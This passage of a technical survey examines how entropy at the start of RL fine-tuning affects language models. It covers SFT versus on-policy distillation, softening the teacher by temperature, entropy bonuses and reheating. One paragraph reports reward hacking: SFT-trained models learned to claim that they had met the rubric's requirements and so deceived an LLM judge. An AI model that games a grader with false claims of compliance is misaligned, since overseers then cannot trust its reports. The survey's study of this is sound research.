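*RL Starts before RL* provides a second case of catching up, with Qwen3-VL-8B on twenty benchmarks. SFT reduced the model's entropy at reasoning words from 0.622 to 0.214 nats and its average score from 58.8 to 52.9. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 61.3, almost level with the 61.7 of the model without a warm start. The SFT model gained more than any other model in the comparison despite starting with the lowest entropy, probably because its score had fallen the most beforehand.

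In a comparison of two forms of OPD, however, the version with more entropy scored higher after reinforcement learning. Forward KL left an entropy of 0.952 nats and reverse KL left 0.629. With reinforcement learning, forward KL's score rose from 60.2 to 64.9 and reverse KL's from 60.7 to 63.0. When the student trained on the teacher's text instead of its own, reverse KL finished ahead, 61.9 to 59.2. If forward KL again preserved more entropy, as it did in Zucchet and Linderman's experiments, the extra entropy was not enough to make it the better starting point.

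High starting entropy can also fall quickly. In *DeReason* (2026), a model with no warm start began reinforcement learning with an entropy of about 2.0, compared with 0.30 for one that had been through SFT. The first model lost most of its entropy in 20 updates, settled below 0.10 and eventually had less entropy than the SFT model. Anyone comparing only the starting entropies would have wrongly predicted which model would explore more later.

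### Similar entropy with different results

Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, compared starting points that differed much less in entropy. They trained agents that type commands into a computer terminal. Ordinary SFT teaches such an agent to predict only the commands in recorded attempts. The researchers also trained a version to predict the terminal's output, using the same 50,000 recordings and the same number of updates. A third version trained for one epoch on the output and then one on the commands.

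The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that were not part of training.

| What SFT taught the model to predict | Entropy before GRPO | pass@16 before GRPO | Entropy after GRPO | pass@1 after GRPO | pass@16 after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | 0.683 | 24.7 | 0.716 | 12.3 | 23.6 |
| Commands and output together | 0.706 | 22.5 | 0.779 | 11.0 | 27.0 |
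| Output first, then commands | 0.704 | 24.7 | 0.684 | 11.9 | 23.6 |

The two versions that learned from the output had almost the same entropy before GRPO but ended up 3.4 points apart on pass@16. The order in which they learned commands and output therefore had an effect that could not be predicted from their starting entropy. Learning commands and output together lowered pass@1, the success rate for a single attempt, compared with learning commands alone. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, learning them together raised both pass@1 and pass@16.

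The policy with the highest entropy, 0.804, did not solve the most tasks. It was trained on commands and output together during SFT, and it continued learning to predict output during reinforcement learning. It solved 22 tasks at least once, compared with 24 for the version that used ordinary GRPO after the same SFT.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether more randomness alone would help the command-only model. After GRPO, they raised its sampling temperature from 0.6 to 0.64 so that its entropy matched that of the model trained on both commands and output. None of its scores changed by more than 0.7 points, and it solved no additional tasks. The useful variation seems to have been in particular parts of the commands, such as file paths and options. But they raised the temperature only after training, so the test does not show what extra entropy would have done during GRPO.

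Similarly, in a control for SFT, the researchers trained a model on commands paired with output from unrelated recordings. Its entropy was 0.702, close to that of the model trained on correctly paired text, but its success rate on a single attempt was only 3.7 per cent, compared with 7.9 per cent for the correctly trained model. Confusing training data can evidently raise entropy without giving the model better alternatives.

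The differences after GRPO are modest. A gap of 3.4 points equals three of the 89 tasks, and the standard errors on pass@16 are about 1.3 points. These standard errors reflect chance variation between attempts, but not between training runs.

### What else changed along with entropy

The compared models were often trained on different problems. In Shen's study, OPD used all 2,101 geometry problems, while SFT used only the 807 that the teacher had solved within four attempts. Missing the hardest problems could have lowered the SFT models' entropy and pass@16, so it is hard to attribute the higher entropy to OPD itself. The finding that models with different entropy reached similar final scores still stands.

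Wang and colleagues used the same teacher for SFT and OPD and gave it the rubric as privileged information. The SFT models learned whole responses that the teacher had written to satisfy the rubric, including some claims to have met its requirements. During reinforcement learning on science questions, those claims became a way to deceive the judge. After 600 updates, a keyword search flagged 75.2 per cent of the SFT model's responses and 1.7 per cent of the OPD model's. Stricter grading lowered the SFT model's average reward from 0.830 to 0.404 and the OPD model's from 0.894 to 0.889.

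This habit could weaken later learning even without low entropy. The rubric gave all eight responses full marks in 41.2 per cent of the SFT model's groups, so in those groups it did not reward real answers more than empty claims. The quality of the examples mattered less in another test, which used medical questions and three seeds. After 300 reinforcement learning updates, results were similar whether SFT had used the teacher's highest-scoring or lowest-scoring responses.

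Memorisation is the hardest confound to remove. Memorising fixed responses also lowers entropy, so either the memorisation or the low entropy could cause poor results later. In Liu and colleagues' study, the 32-epoch model had also moved much further from its original parameters than the 2-epoch model, and reinforcement learning reversed little of that movement.

Liu and colleagues restored much of the lost ability to learn by averaging the overtrained model's parameters with those of the original model, then resetting the neurons that contributed most to its excessive confidence. This raised entropy but also undid some of the memorisation and parameter movement, so it is unclear which of these changes mattered.

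Attempts to raise entropy more directly have had less success. Wang and colleagues increased the entropy of an SFT model by sampling the teacher's examples more randomly, but its reward after 200 updates was no higher. In *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026), an entropy bonus during GRPO brought entropy to 0.758, close to the 0.742 of a more successful method, but the model still did worse than one trained with ordinary GRPO and often produced repetitive text. Both results suggest that the amount of entropy matters less than which alternatives the model gives probability to.

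Many of the comparisons also rely on a single training run for each start. Shen measured the uncertainty from the limited number of test problems but did not repeat training with different seeds. This is a serious limitation when only some runs collapse, because the result of one unlucky run can be mistaken for an effect of the start. Shi and colleagues repeated their runs, which makes their comparison of checkpoints more reliable but does not separate the effect of entropy from that of memorisation.

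### An experiment that varies only entropy

To isolate the effect of entropy, researchers could fine-tune one model on the same examples for a short or a long time. They could then copy each version and multiply the copy's logits by a constant, to sharpen the output distribution of the briefly trained copy and flatten that of the heavily trained one. Building this scaling into the last layer would change the model's entropy without removing anything it had memorised.

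| | Low entropy | High entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Short fine-tuning | Sharpened copy | Original version |
| Long fine-tuning | Original version | Flattened copy |

If low entropy causes the harm, the sharpened copy should learn poorly despite its short fine-tuning, and the flattened copy should recover. If memorisation or parameter movement causes it, each copy should learn about as well as its original. Liu and colleagues' two checkpoints would suit this test because they had similar accuracy but very different entropy.

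Equal starting scores would be difficult to preserve. Scaling the logits would not change the answers of a model that always chooses the most probable token, but reinforcement learning samples tokens, and small changes in their probabilities add up over a long response. If each token in a 1,000-token solution has a probability of 0.999 and a single alternative, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.1 reduces the probability of the whole solution from 37 to 15 per cent. Researchers would probably need to flatten the distribution only where several continuations are reasonable, and check that the average reward and pass@k still matched.

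Each version would also need its own learning rate, because changing the scale of the logits changes the size of the gradients. All versions should use the same problems, and these should leave enough room for improvement to reveal a difference. The sampling rules should not exclude rare tokens. Running several seeds per version would show whether low entropy makes learning worse on average or mainly makes collapse more likely.

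## Does softening the teacher help?

Softening a teacher can help a student that will later learn from reward, if the actions that softening makes more likely include some good ones. The best results so far come from methods that add a limited amount of entropy, and where they add it seems to matter. Sampling examples more randomly from a teacher did not help in the one direct test. Repeated softening can drive a model's entropy out of control.

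### What a higher temperature changes

The usual way to soften a teacher is to raise its temperature above 1. Suppose a teacher chooses among four actions, and its most likely action, A, earns a reward of 0.8, while its least likely, D, earns 1.

| Action | Reward | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.900 | 0.652 |
| B | 0 | 0.070 | 0.182 |
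| C | 0 | 0.020 | 0.097 |
| D | 1 | 0.010 | 0.069 |

Raising the temperature to 2 makes each probability proportional to the square root of its original value, which increases the teacher's entropy from 0.405 to 0.999 nats. A student that copies the softened teacher has a 68 per cent chance of trying D at least once in sixteen attempts, compared with 15 per cent for a student that copies the original.

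But softening also raises the share of attempts that go to B and C, which earn nothing, from 9 to 28 per cent, and the average reward falls from 0.73 to 0.59. Temperature scaling uses only the logits, so the probabilities would be the same if B earned 1 and D earned nothing. It preserves the teacher's ranking but adds no information about which alternatives are good, so the student has to learn that from reward.

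Softening the teacher has a bigger downside when the vocabulary is large. Suppose a language model gives one token a probability of 0.999 and spreads the rest evenly over 99,999 others. Together, those other tokens get 2 per cent of the probability at temperature 1.2, 32 per cent at 1.5 and 91 per cent at 2. Real models spread the remainder much less evenly, so this is close to a worst case.

Softer targets also give weaker guidance. At temperature 2, A's lead over D in log-probability falls from 4.5 to 2.25 nats. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* proves that the teacher's contribution to the reverse KL gradient vanishes as its distribution approaches uniform, because a uniform teacher gives every token the same log-probability.

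### Softening one model or both

Many distillation methods divide both the teacher's and the student's logits by the same temperature during training. A student that matches the four-action teacher under this scheme has the same logits as the teacher, apart from an added constant. When the student runs at temperature 1, it therefore reproduces the teacher's original probabilities of 0.900, 0.070, 0.020 and 0.010. It learns the softened probabilities only if training applies the temperature to the teacher alone.

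Softening both models still changes what the student learns, because rare actions count for more in the loss. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation*, tested this with two pairs of older language models and a fixed set of teacher responses. They tried six temperatures from 1.5 to 4 and reported the best one for each loss. The scores, averaged over three instruction-following benchmarks, measure how closely a response's wording matches a reference answer.

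| Student | Loss | Score at temperature 1 | Score at best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Base | Forward KL | 19.70 | 25.53 |
| GPT-2 Base | Reverse KL | 23.21 | 23.70 |
| OPT-1.3B | Forward KL | 25.00 | 29.08 |
| OPT-1.3B | Reverse KL | 25.17 | 28.63 |

Luong and Chen argue that forward KL benefits more because it uses the teacher's probabilities directly as weights, and at temperature 1 those weights are close to zero for rare tokens. They also prove that the two losses have the same gradient in the limit of high temperature, where both match the student's logits to the teacher's. The difference between the losses was large for GPT-2 but small for OPT.

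The size of the GPT-2 gain is also uncertain. The paper's tables imply that forward KL improved by 4.4 points over all five benchmarks, but its text reports 1.6. The experiments show that temperature can help a small student imitate its teacher, but they included no reinforcement learning, so they don't show that a less certain student learns better from reward.

### The smallest change that adds entropy

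Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning While Staying Curious*, give a mathematical reason for using temperature to soften a policy. Suppose the new policy must have at least Δ more nats of entropy than the old one. They look for the policy that minimises

KL(new ‖ old), subject to H(new) ≥ H(old) + Δ

Setting the derivatives to zero, with a multiplier λ for the entropy condition, gives

log new(a) = log old(a) / (1 + λ) + constant

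This is the old policy at temperature 1 + λ. Entropy rises steadily with temperature, so exactly one temperature adds the required amount. In the four-action example, temperature 2 gives a KL of 0.250 nats from the original teacher, compared with 0.274 for mixing the teacher with a uniform distribution until it has the same entropy. The theorem guarantees that the softened policy stays close to the original, but it does not take rewards into account, so it cannot guarantee that the extra entropy is useful.

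Their method, CurioSFT, uses such softened policies to preserve entropy during supervised fine-tuning. The teacher is a separate copy of the model being trained, refreshed every five updates and run at a higher temperature. For each token y in an example solution, the loss is

−log S(y) + ½ · [log S(y) − log T(y)]²

The first term is ordinary SFT, and the second pulls the student's probability S(y) towards the softened teacher's probability T(y).

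CurioSFT chooses a temperature for each token. Wang, Gu and colleagues wanted more entropy at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where reasoning can branch, and little change at names and numbers. If the teacher's entropy at a token is H, the target increase in nats is

Δ = 0.5 · σ(2 · (H − 1.2))

where σ is the logistic function. The increase is 0.25 nats when H is 1.2 and approaches 0.5 at very uncertain tokens. A search then finds the temperature that produces it, within limits of 1.1 and 1.5.

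The rule adds less entropy at confident tokens, but it can still soften them considerably. For a token with probabilities 0.9/0.1, it adds 0.074 nats, which requires a temperature of about 1.19. For one with probabilities 0.999/0.001, it adds only 0.042 nats, but this requires a temperature of about 1.46 and makes the second option almost nine times as likely, at 0.009.

### Results before and after reinforcement learning

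Wang, Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 46,000 math problems with solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, then trained it with GRPO for 500 updates. The table compares CurioSFT with ordinary SFT, PSFT (which limits how fast a token's probability can rise) and GEM (which discourages overconfident distributions). The "other" scores are averages over three tests of science and general knowledge.

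| Fine-tuning method | Entropy before GRPO (nats) | Maths before GRPO | Maths after GRPO | Other before GRPO | Other after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.31 | 48.5 | 53.7 | 51.3 | 59.3 |
| GEM | 0.66 | 49.3 | 56.2 | 53.7 | 59.4 |
| PSFT | 0.32 | 50.3 | 56.8 | 51.5 | 61.1 |
| CurioSFT | 0.43 | 51.0 | 58.7 | 54.2 | 61.7 |

CurioSFT had the best average scores at both stages, and its lead over SFT in mathematics grew from 2.5 to 5.0 points during GRPO. With two other base models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, it finished 2.3 and 2.0 points ahead of SFT.

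Entropy alone does not explain the ranking. PSFT had almost the same entropy as SFT but finished 3.1 points ahead of it in mathematics, while GEM had by far the highest entropy and finished behind both PSFT and CurioSFT. The base model's entropy was 0.15 nats on the same measure, so even ordinary SFT made the model less certain.

Softening every token at a fixed temperature of 1.3 gave an entropy of 0.45 nats, slightly more than the adaptive rule, but lower scores of 49.8 in mathematics and 52.2 on the other tests. Its gain over SFT was about half of CurioSFT's in mathematics and a third of CurioSFT's on the other tests. The researchers did not train this version further with GRPO, so it is unclear how much of the 5-point lead depends on varying the temperature.

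### The case against a uniform entropy loss

A simpler method would add a reward for entropy to the SFT loss at every token. Wang, Gu and colleagues object that this pulls every distribution towards uniform, since

KL(student ‖ uniform) = log V − H(student)

where V is the size of the vocabulary. Fine-tuning uses fixed examples, so the model also gets no feedback on whether the added entropy leads to valid solutions or just to noise.

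The entropy loss was hard to tune in these experiments. A small weight barely changed entropy, and weights of 0.08 or more made it explode. An intermediate weight of 0.06 raised entropy without improving pass@32. In the main comparison, the entropy loss lowered the average score from 48.5 to 48.1 in mathematics and from 51.3 to 50.4 on the other tests.

Applying the entropy loss only to the most uncertain fifth of tokens raised the score on the other tests to 52.3. This supports the view that added entropy does the most damage at tokens where the model is confident, perhaps because many of them contain facts. It also suggests that much of the problem comes from which tokens receive the entropy loss, and developers can change that without softening the teacher.

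### Reheating a collapsed model

Softening can also restore entropy that a model has already lost. In *Internalize the Temperature*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, until their entropy fell below 0.08 nats. Each model then generated its own text and learned to match its own probabilities at temperature 1.2. Entropy rose above 0.12 nats after 6 updates for the smaller model and 15 for the larger, and reinforcement learning then resumed.

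The table shows average accuracy and pass@8 over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | 4B accuracy | 4B pass@8 | 8B accuracy | 8B pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 29.40 | 43.27 | 34.27 | 51.60 |
| DAPO, later sampling at temperature 1.2 | 30.86 | 44.70 | 35.93 | 52.66 |
| DAPO, reheated with reverse KL | 30.98 | 45.41 | 36.02 | 50.12 |
| DAPO, reheated with forward KL | 31.46 | 46.05 | 36.60 | 54.74 |

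Reheating with forward KL gave the best averages, with accuracy 2.1 and 2.3 points above DAPO. Sampling at a higher temperature when training resumed gave most of the same gain. The reheated 8B model had a larger lead over this simpler method in pass@8, but almost all of that lead comes from three extra problems solved across two 30-problem competitions.

The reheated models resemble the flattened copy in the test proposed above, because reheating gave them no new solutions or rewards. Accuracy stayed about the same during reheating, and in a smaller model the ten most likely tokens at each position hardly changed. The later gains are therefore fairly good evidence that low entropy was itself holding these models back. But reinforcement learning had caused their entropy collapse, so the result may not carry over to a student that became certain by copying its teacher or memorising examples.

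Reheating also made training more stable on a small set of 2,048 problems. With DAPO alone, entropy fell below 0.04 nats and the reward began to decline after about 200 updates. With reheating, entropy fell slowly and the reward did not decline. Gains in programming were smaller. Accuracy on the HumanEval benchmark rose from 83.5 to 84.3 per cent.

### Why reheating can run away

The teacher's exact temperature made little difference to the collapsed model's entropy. Yang, Yu and colleagues compared teachers at temperatures of 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0, using forward KL, and the resulting entropies were within 0.01 nats of each other. They suggest that the model's logits were so far apart that all three teachers pushed it in nearly the same direction. They compared only entropy during reheating, so the three temperatures could still lead to different results after reinforcement learning.

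For reverse KL, they derived an exact relation. When a model's teacher is its own softened distribution, the update to its logits is

(1 − 1/τ) · (gradient of the model's entropy)

where τ is the teacher's temperature. The temperature changes only the size of the update, which is three times as large at 2.0 as at 1.2. The direction is the same as for an entropy bonus, so a softened self-teacher is not always very different from rewarding entropy directly.

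The teacher also becomes softer whenever the student does, so training has no fixed endpoint. Suppose a 0.999/0.001 policy exactly matched its own distribution at temperature 1.2, then repeated the process with a new teacher made from the updated policy each time. After ten rounds it would be at about 0.75/0.25, and further rounds would move it closer to uniform.

Yang, Yu and colleagues saw this happen when they applied the method to Qwen3-8B-Base before any reinforcement learning. Its entropy started at about 0.8 nats and passed 7 by the seventeenth update. The collapsed version's entropy also rose eventually. In a longer run with smaller batches, it stayed below 0.15 nats for about 16 updates, then climbed to roughly 2.5 by update 31. Reheating therefore needs a low starting entropy and a rule for stopping. CurioSFT has some protection because its SFT loss keeps pulling the student back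 towards the example solutions.

### Changing a teacher's entropy but not its preferences

The most direct evidence on teacher entropy comes from Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*. At each token of the student's text, they adjusted one teacher's temperature so that its entropy exactly matched another teacher's. This left the first teacher's ranking of tokens unchanged.

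One student was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Its successful teacher, JustRL-1.5B, was the same model after further reinforcement learning. The table shows the student's gain after 100 updates of on-policy distillation, averaged over six mathematics competitions.

| Source of token ranking | Source of entropy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| JustRL-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | 4.8 |
| Student itself | JustRL-1.5B | 2.2 |
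| Student itself | Student itself | None expected |

The researchers did not need to run the last case, because an exact copy of the student has nothing to teach it. Changing only the temperatures allowed this copy to deliver almost half of the full gain. In the reverse test, JustRL-1.5B kept most of its benefit with the student's entropy instead of its own. A second student, Qwen3-1.7B, showed the same pattern with a different pair of teachers.

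The earlier point that temperature cannot add knowledge holds for a single temperature applied to every token. Setting it separately for each token can add information about where alternatives are worth considering, which here came from a better-trained model. The method also sharpens the teacher wherever that model is more certain, so the result supports increasing entropy only where it is warranted, rather than softening the teacher in general.

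Across ten pairs of students and teachers, the initial difference in average entropy had a rank correlation of only 0.20 with the eventual gain. A measure of how closely the two models' entropies rose and fell together had a rank correlation of 0.98, with lower initial agreement predicting larger gains. Ten pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and they involved only two small students and only mathematics problems.

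Sharpening a teacher appears to be risky. Besides the instability at a teacher temperature of 0.2, *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* reports that lowering both models' temperatures to 0.8 also hurt, which the paper attributes partly to less varied samples. Neither experiment tested a temperature above 1, so they don't show whether a softer teacher would beat the original.

### More random examples did not help

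In ordinary SFT, the student trains only on finished responses, so developers cannot give it a softened distribution directly, but they can sample those responses at a higher temperature. Wang, Shi and colleagues tested this in *OPD Before RL*, sampling four responses from Qwen2.5-32B to each of 4,500 medical prompts. They changed temperature together with top-p, which restricts sampling to the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a set threshold.

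| Preparation | Temperature | Top-p | Training reward after 200 reinforcement learning updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, standard examples | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.711 |
| SFT, more random examples | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.709 |
| OPD | – | – | 0.776 |

Making the examples more random raised the SFT model's entropy, though not to the OPD model's level, and did not raise its later reward. The comparison covers only the first 200 updates and uses the training reward rather than a held-out test, but it shows no sign of even a small benefit.

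The four-action teacher suggests one reason. With the standard settings, top-p sampling always picks A, because A alone accounts for more than 80 per cent of the probability. With the more random settings, A, B and C appear 86, 10 and 4 per cent of the time, so the student sees more of the teacher's mediocre alternatives, but D, the rarest action, still never appears. For a teacher with action probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, the more random settings change nothing, because the first action's probability still exceeds 95 per cent.

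Sampling also gives the student only one token at each position, chosen partly by chance, and the rest of the response continues from that token. OPD instead gave the student up to 256 of the teacher's token probabilities at each position in the student's own text. OPD's advantage may come from this fuller information, from training on the student's own text or from both, so the comparison does not isolate the value of soft targets.

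### When is softening worth trying?

Softening the teacher is most promising when the teacher gives a useful action too little probability and the student will go on to learn from reward. In TigerDoor, the teacher that opens the correct door with probability 0.999 listens 0.05 per cent of the time at temperature 1 and 2.1 per cent at temperature 2. A student that copies the softened teacher has a 29 per cent chance of listening at least once in sixteen games, and can then learn from the reward that listening helps. Softening would not help if the teacher gave listening a probability of exactly zero, because the probability would stay zero at any temperature.

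Without later reinforcement learning, softening a teacher whose original ranking was good mostly adds mistakes. Developers can avoid some of these mistakes at test time by sampling from the finished student at a lower temperature. Zucchet and Linderman suggest that this could recover part of the accuracy their students lost under forward KL, which left the students with more entropy. Wang, Gu and colleagues tested their models at a temperature of 0.6, so their results do not show the full loss of accuracy from CurioSFT's extra entropy.

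Softening is also a poor remedy when the teacher is overconfident only in unfamiliar states. A single temperature weakens its reliable guidance as well as its unreliable guidance, a problem that Gaussian-process teachers avoid. If the teacher is already uncertain where it should be, the targeted forward KL that Jin, Min and colleagues proposed can preserve the teacher's alternatives in the student without softening the teacher.

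## What do entropy bonuses and related changes to the learning rule achieve?

An entropy bonus rewards a student for keeping its choices varied while it learns a task. In small problems it speeds up learning, but it also leaves the student more random than the task requires. In language models, the right size for a fixed bonus is hard to choose. More selective methods can keep entropy up, but they have barely improved average accuracy.

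### Faster learning towards a biased target

With a bonus of weight β, training maximises

expected reward + β · H(π)

For a single state, the best policy under this objective is

π(a) = exp(r(a)/β) / Σ_b exp(r(b)/β)

With an entropy bonus weighted by β, the optimal policy is a softmax with the rewards as logits and β as the temperature. The bonus changes the gradient as if each action earned an extra reward of −β · log π(a), so rare actions gain the most. With β = 0.1, an action with probability 0.001 gets an extra reward of 0.69.

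However, the softmax rule still multiplies the change in each logit by the action's probability, so the bonus only partly makes up for a peaked initial policy. The table shows the bonus's effect on a 0.999/0.001 policy when only the second action earns a reward of 1. The calculation uses exact gradients and a learning rate of 1.

| Weight of the bonus | Updates until the better action leads | Final probability of the better action |
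|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 510 | 1 |
| 0.1 | About 320 | 0.99995 |
| 1 | About 80 | 0.731 |

With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the better action becomes the more probable one six times sooner, but the final policy still takes the wrong action 27 per cent of the time.

Mei and colleagues proved that a bonus speeds up convergence in general, again for exact gradients. Without a bonus, the shortfall in reward after t updates is eventually at least Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the best action's lead over the next best. With a bonus, the shortfall on the combined objective shrinks exponentially. The guaranteed speed depends on the policy's rarest action, because each update closes at least a fraction

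β · η · (lowest action probability)

of the distance to the target logits. For the 0.999/0.001 policy with β = 0.1 and η = 1, that is only one part in 10,000. Exponential convergence can therefore still be slow from a peaked start.

A bonus can also help when a second-best action slows the learning of the best one. In the three-armed bandit with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, the policy from the bad start reaches probabilities of about 0.01, 0.97 and 0.02. At that point the second arm's logit rises almost 13 times as fast as the best arm's. With a bonus of weight 0.1, the best arm's logit rises about twice as fast as the second arm's. But the final policy chooses the best arm only 73 per cent of the time, because that arm's 0.1 lead in reward is small compared with the bonus.

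Mei and colleagues suggest two ways to remove this bias. One is to train with the bonus until the best action is the most likely, then switch it off. The guaranteed length of the first stage is proportional to e^(1/β), where β is the bonus's weight. This factor is about 2.7 for a weight of 1 and 22,000 for a weight of 0.1. The other is to reduce the weight gradually, for which they proved only partial results. They also point out that the bonus encourages a rare action equally whether the student has never tried it or has tried it many times without success.

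### A bonus compared with a softer teacher

Suppose the student also pays a reverse KL penalty of weight α for departing from a teacher. The objective is then

Σ_a S(a) · Q(a) − α · Σ_a S(a) · log[S(a) / T(a)] + β · H(S)

where Q(a) is the value of action a. Collecting the terms that contain log S(a) gives

Σ_a S(a) · [Q(a) + α · log T(a)] − (α + β) · Σ_a S(a) · log S(a)

This has the same form as a reward plus an entropy bonus of weight α + β, so the best policy is

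S(a) ∝ exp([Q(a) + α · log T(a)] / (α + β))

*SAGE* derives this result for whole responses from a language model, and *FERPO* (2026) does so for continuous actions. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) shows that the bonus equals, apart from a constant, a KL penalty towards a uniform policy, so the student is in effect following two teachers, one confident and one that gives every action the same probability.

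Softening the teacher to temperature τ instead replaces log T(a) with log T(a)/τ and leaves the penalty's weight at α. The table shows how often the student takes the teacher's rare action under each of the two remedies, for a 0.999/0.001 teacher with α = 1.

| Rare action's lead in value | Neither remedy | Bonus with β = 1 | Teacher at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.00005 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
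| 0 | 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.124 | 0.389 |
| 6.907 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.969 |
| 10 | 0.957 | 0.824 | 0.999 |

When the rare action is worth 3 more, the student takes it about 2 per cent of the time with neither remedy, 12 per cent with the bonus and 39 per cent with the softened teacher. With or without the bonus, the student takes both actions equally often only when the rare action is worth 6.9 more. Softening the teacher halves that difference to 3.45.

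Adding an entropy bonus is equivalent to softening the teacher to temperature 1 + β/α and raising the penalty weight from α to α + β. These two changes cancel when the student is at even odds. Beyond that point the bonus hinders the student, because it discourages certainty even about an action that is better.

These figures come from a derivation rather than an experiment. They describe the best policy under each objective but not how quickly training would find it. Softening also looks good in this example because the teacher gives too little probability to a valuable action. Neither softening nor a bonus can give any probability to an action if the teacher's probability for it is exactly zero.

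### Tasks that need precise actions

In a task with several steps, the bonus also includes the student's expected entropy at later steps. It can therefore favour situations where many actions are equally bad over ones where one precise action succeeds. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows this with a two-step problem.

The student first picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state and a positive one to a bad state. In the good state, a second number between −0.1 and 0.1 gives a reward of 1, and any other number gives −20. In the bad state, every number gives −1.

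Choosing evenly over an interval gives an entropy equal to the logarithm of its width. With a bonus of weight 1, and ignoring a small discount for delay, the two states are worth

good state: 1 + log 0.2 = −0.61

bad state: −1 + log 2 = −0.31

The bad state is therefore worth more, even though the student always loses there. The good state is worth more again once the weight falls below about 0.87.

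Zhang and colleagues trained two algorithms on this problem. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which maximises reward plus entropy, settled on the wrong half of the first choice, while PPO settled on the right half. They also proved that in any problem with continuous actions, adding suitable extra states can make the best policy under the combined objective as bad as the worst policy, while leaving the best policy for reward alone unchanged. More training would not correct the error, because the policy already maximises the combined objective.

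They then compared the algorithms on simulated control tasks, with five random seeds each. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. It did better on three other tasks, including the hopping robot and a route around a wall, where a less rewarding action early in training could lead to a better policy later.

SAC and PPO differ in more than their use of entropy, so this comparison alone does not show that the bonus caused the failures. Zhang and colleagues tested this more persuasively by training a second network to estimate values without the entropy term and using its estimates wherever the two sets of values differed widely. SAC could then steer the vehicle back to its path and lift the quadrotor towards its route. The method requires comparing values across the possible actions in each state, which Zhang and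 colleagues consider unrealistic for problems with many action dimensions.

These tasks suggest that adding entropy in every state could harm a student with a confident teacher. The teacher may be confident in a state because only one action there avoids failure.

### One weight for a large vocabulary

A language model chooses from a vocabulary of perhaps 150,000 tokens, most of which make no sense at any given point. Suppose one token leads to a reward of 1 and 150,000 others lead to a reward of 0. Under the softmax solution above, a bonus of weight 0.05 leaves the useless tokens with 0.03 per cent of the probability, while a weight of 0.1 leaves them with 87 per cent. The value of choosing the right token also varies from one position to the next, so a weight that has little effect at one position can make the model choose mostly useless tokens at another.

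Even a small chance of producing a useless token adds up over a long response. If the chance is 0.1 per cent per token, a 512-token response avoids useless tokens entirely 60 per cent of the time, and a 4,096-token response does so less than 2 per cent of the time. In *TRE*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with PPO under different token limits. On mathematics problems, weights of 0.001 and 0.0001 helped with a limit of 512 tokens, but every weight they tried reduced accuracy with limits of 4,096 tokens or more.

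Countdown, a task of combining given numbers to reach a target, showed the same pattern at shorter lengths. The two small weights helped with a limit of 32 tokens, but even the smallest stopped helping at 512. A weight of 0.01 lowered accuracy at every limit, and at 512 tokens it cut accuracy from 64.1 per cent to almost zero.

Others have had similar trouble. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) reports that a weight of 0.05 destabilised training and that a bonus can drive a policy to a uniform distribution. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models, concludes from two attempts that a fixed bonus has no stable setting, because the pressure towards low entropy changes during training. That conclusion is too general, since *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites strong results both with and without entropy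 bonuses. The adaptive bonus that Jin and colleagues used also held entropy near a chosen level.

Huang and colleagues reward entropy only among plausible tokens, which are either the two most likely tokens or the smallest set with at least 99 per cent of the probability, depending on the version. They report that this did better than both plain PPO and the ordinary entropy bonus on mathematics, Countdown and general conversation.

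The choice of version would matter for a student that has inherited a sharply peaked distribution from its teacher. If one token has a probability of 0.999, it makes up the whole 99 per cent set, so the second version gives no bonus. The version with two tokens still rewards moving probability to the second most likely token.

### Surges without a bonus

Agents that use tools can also develop too much entropy even without an entropy bonus. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* describes training runs in which entropy fell while the agent learned the correct format for its actions, then repeatedly rose sharply and fell back.

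The paper traces the surges to similarity between successful and failed attempts. When the model represents them similarly, an update that makes a failed attempt less likely also makes successful ones less likely. The policy flattens, so its attempts become more varied. This reduces the interference, and training can concentrate on successful attempts again until attempts become too similar and the cycle restarts.

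During entropy surges, the agents repeated sentences more often and selected product features that were not on the web page. Some of these attempts still earned a reward, which helped these behaviors persist after entropy had fallen. In one run with Llama 3.2-1B on WebShop, a simulated shopping task, the reward fell to zero after a surge.

To reduce the interference, the researchers added a loss that trains the model to distinguish tokens from successful and failed attempts. With this loss, the WebShop run that had failed reached a success rate of 79.7 per cent. Success rates rose on both WebShop and a set of household tasks for all eight combinations of model and algorithm. On WebShop, the gains outside the failed run ranged from 3 to 14 points. An entropy bonus would have raised entropy further during the surges, so an agent may need a method that can lower entropy as well as raise it.

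### Raising the limit on rare tokens

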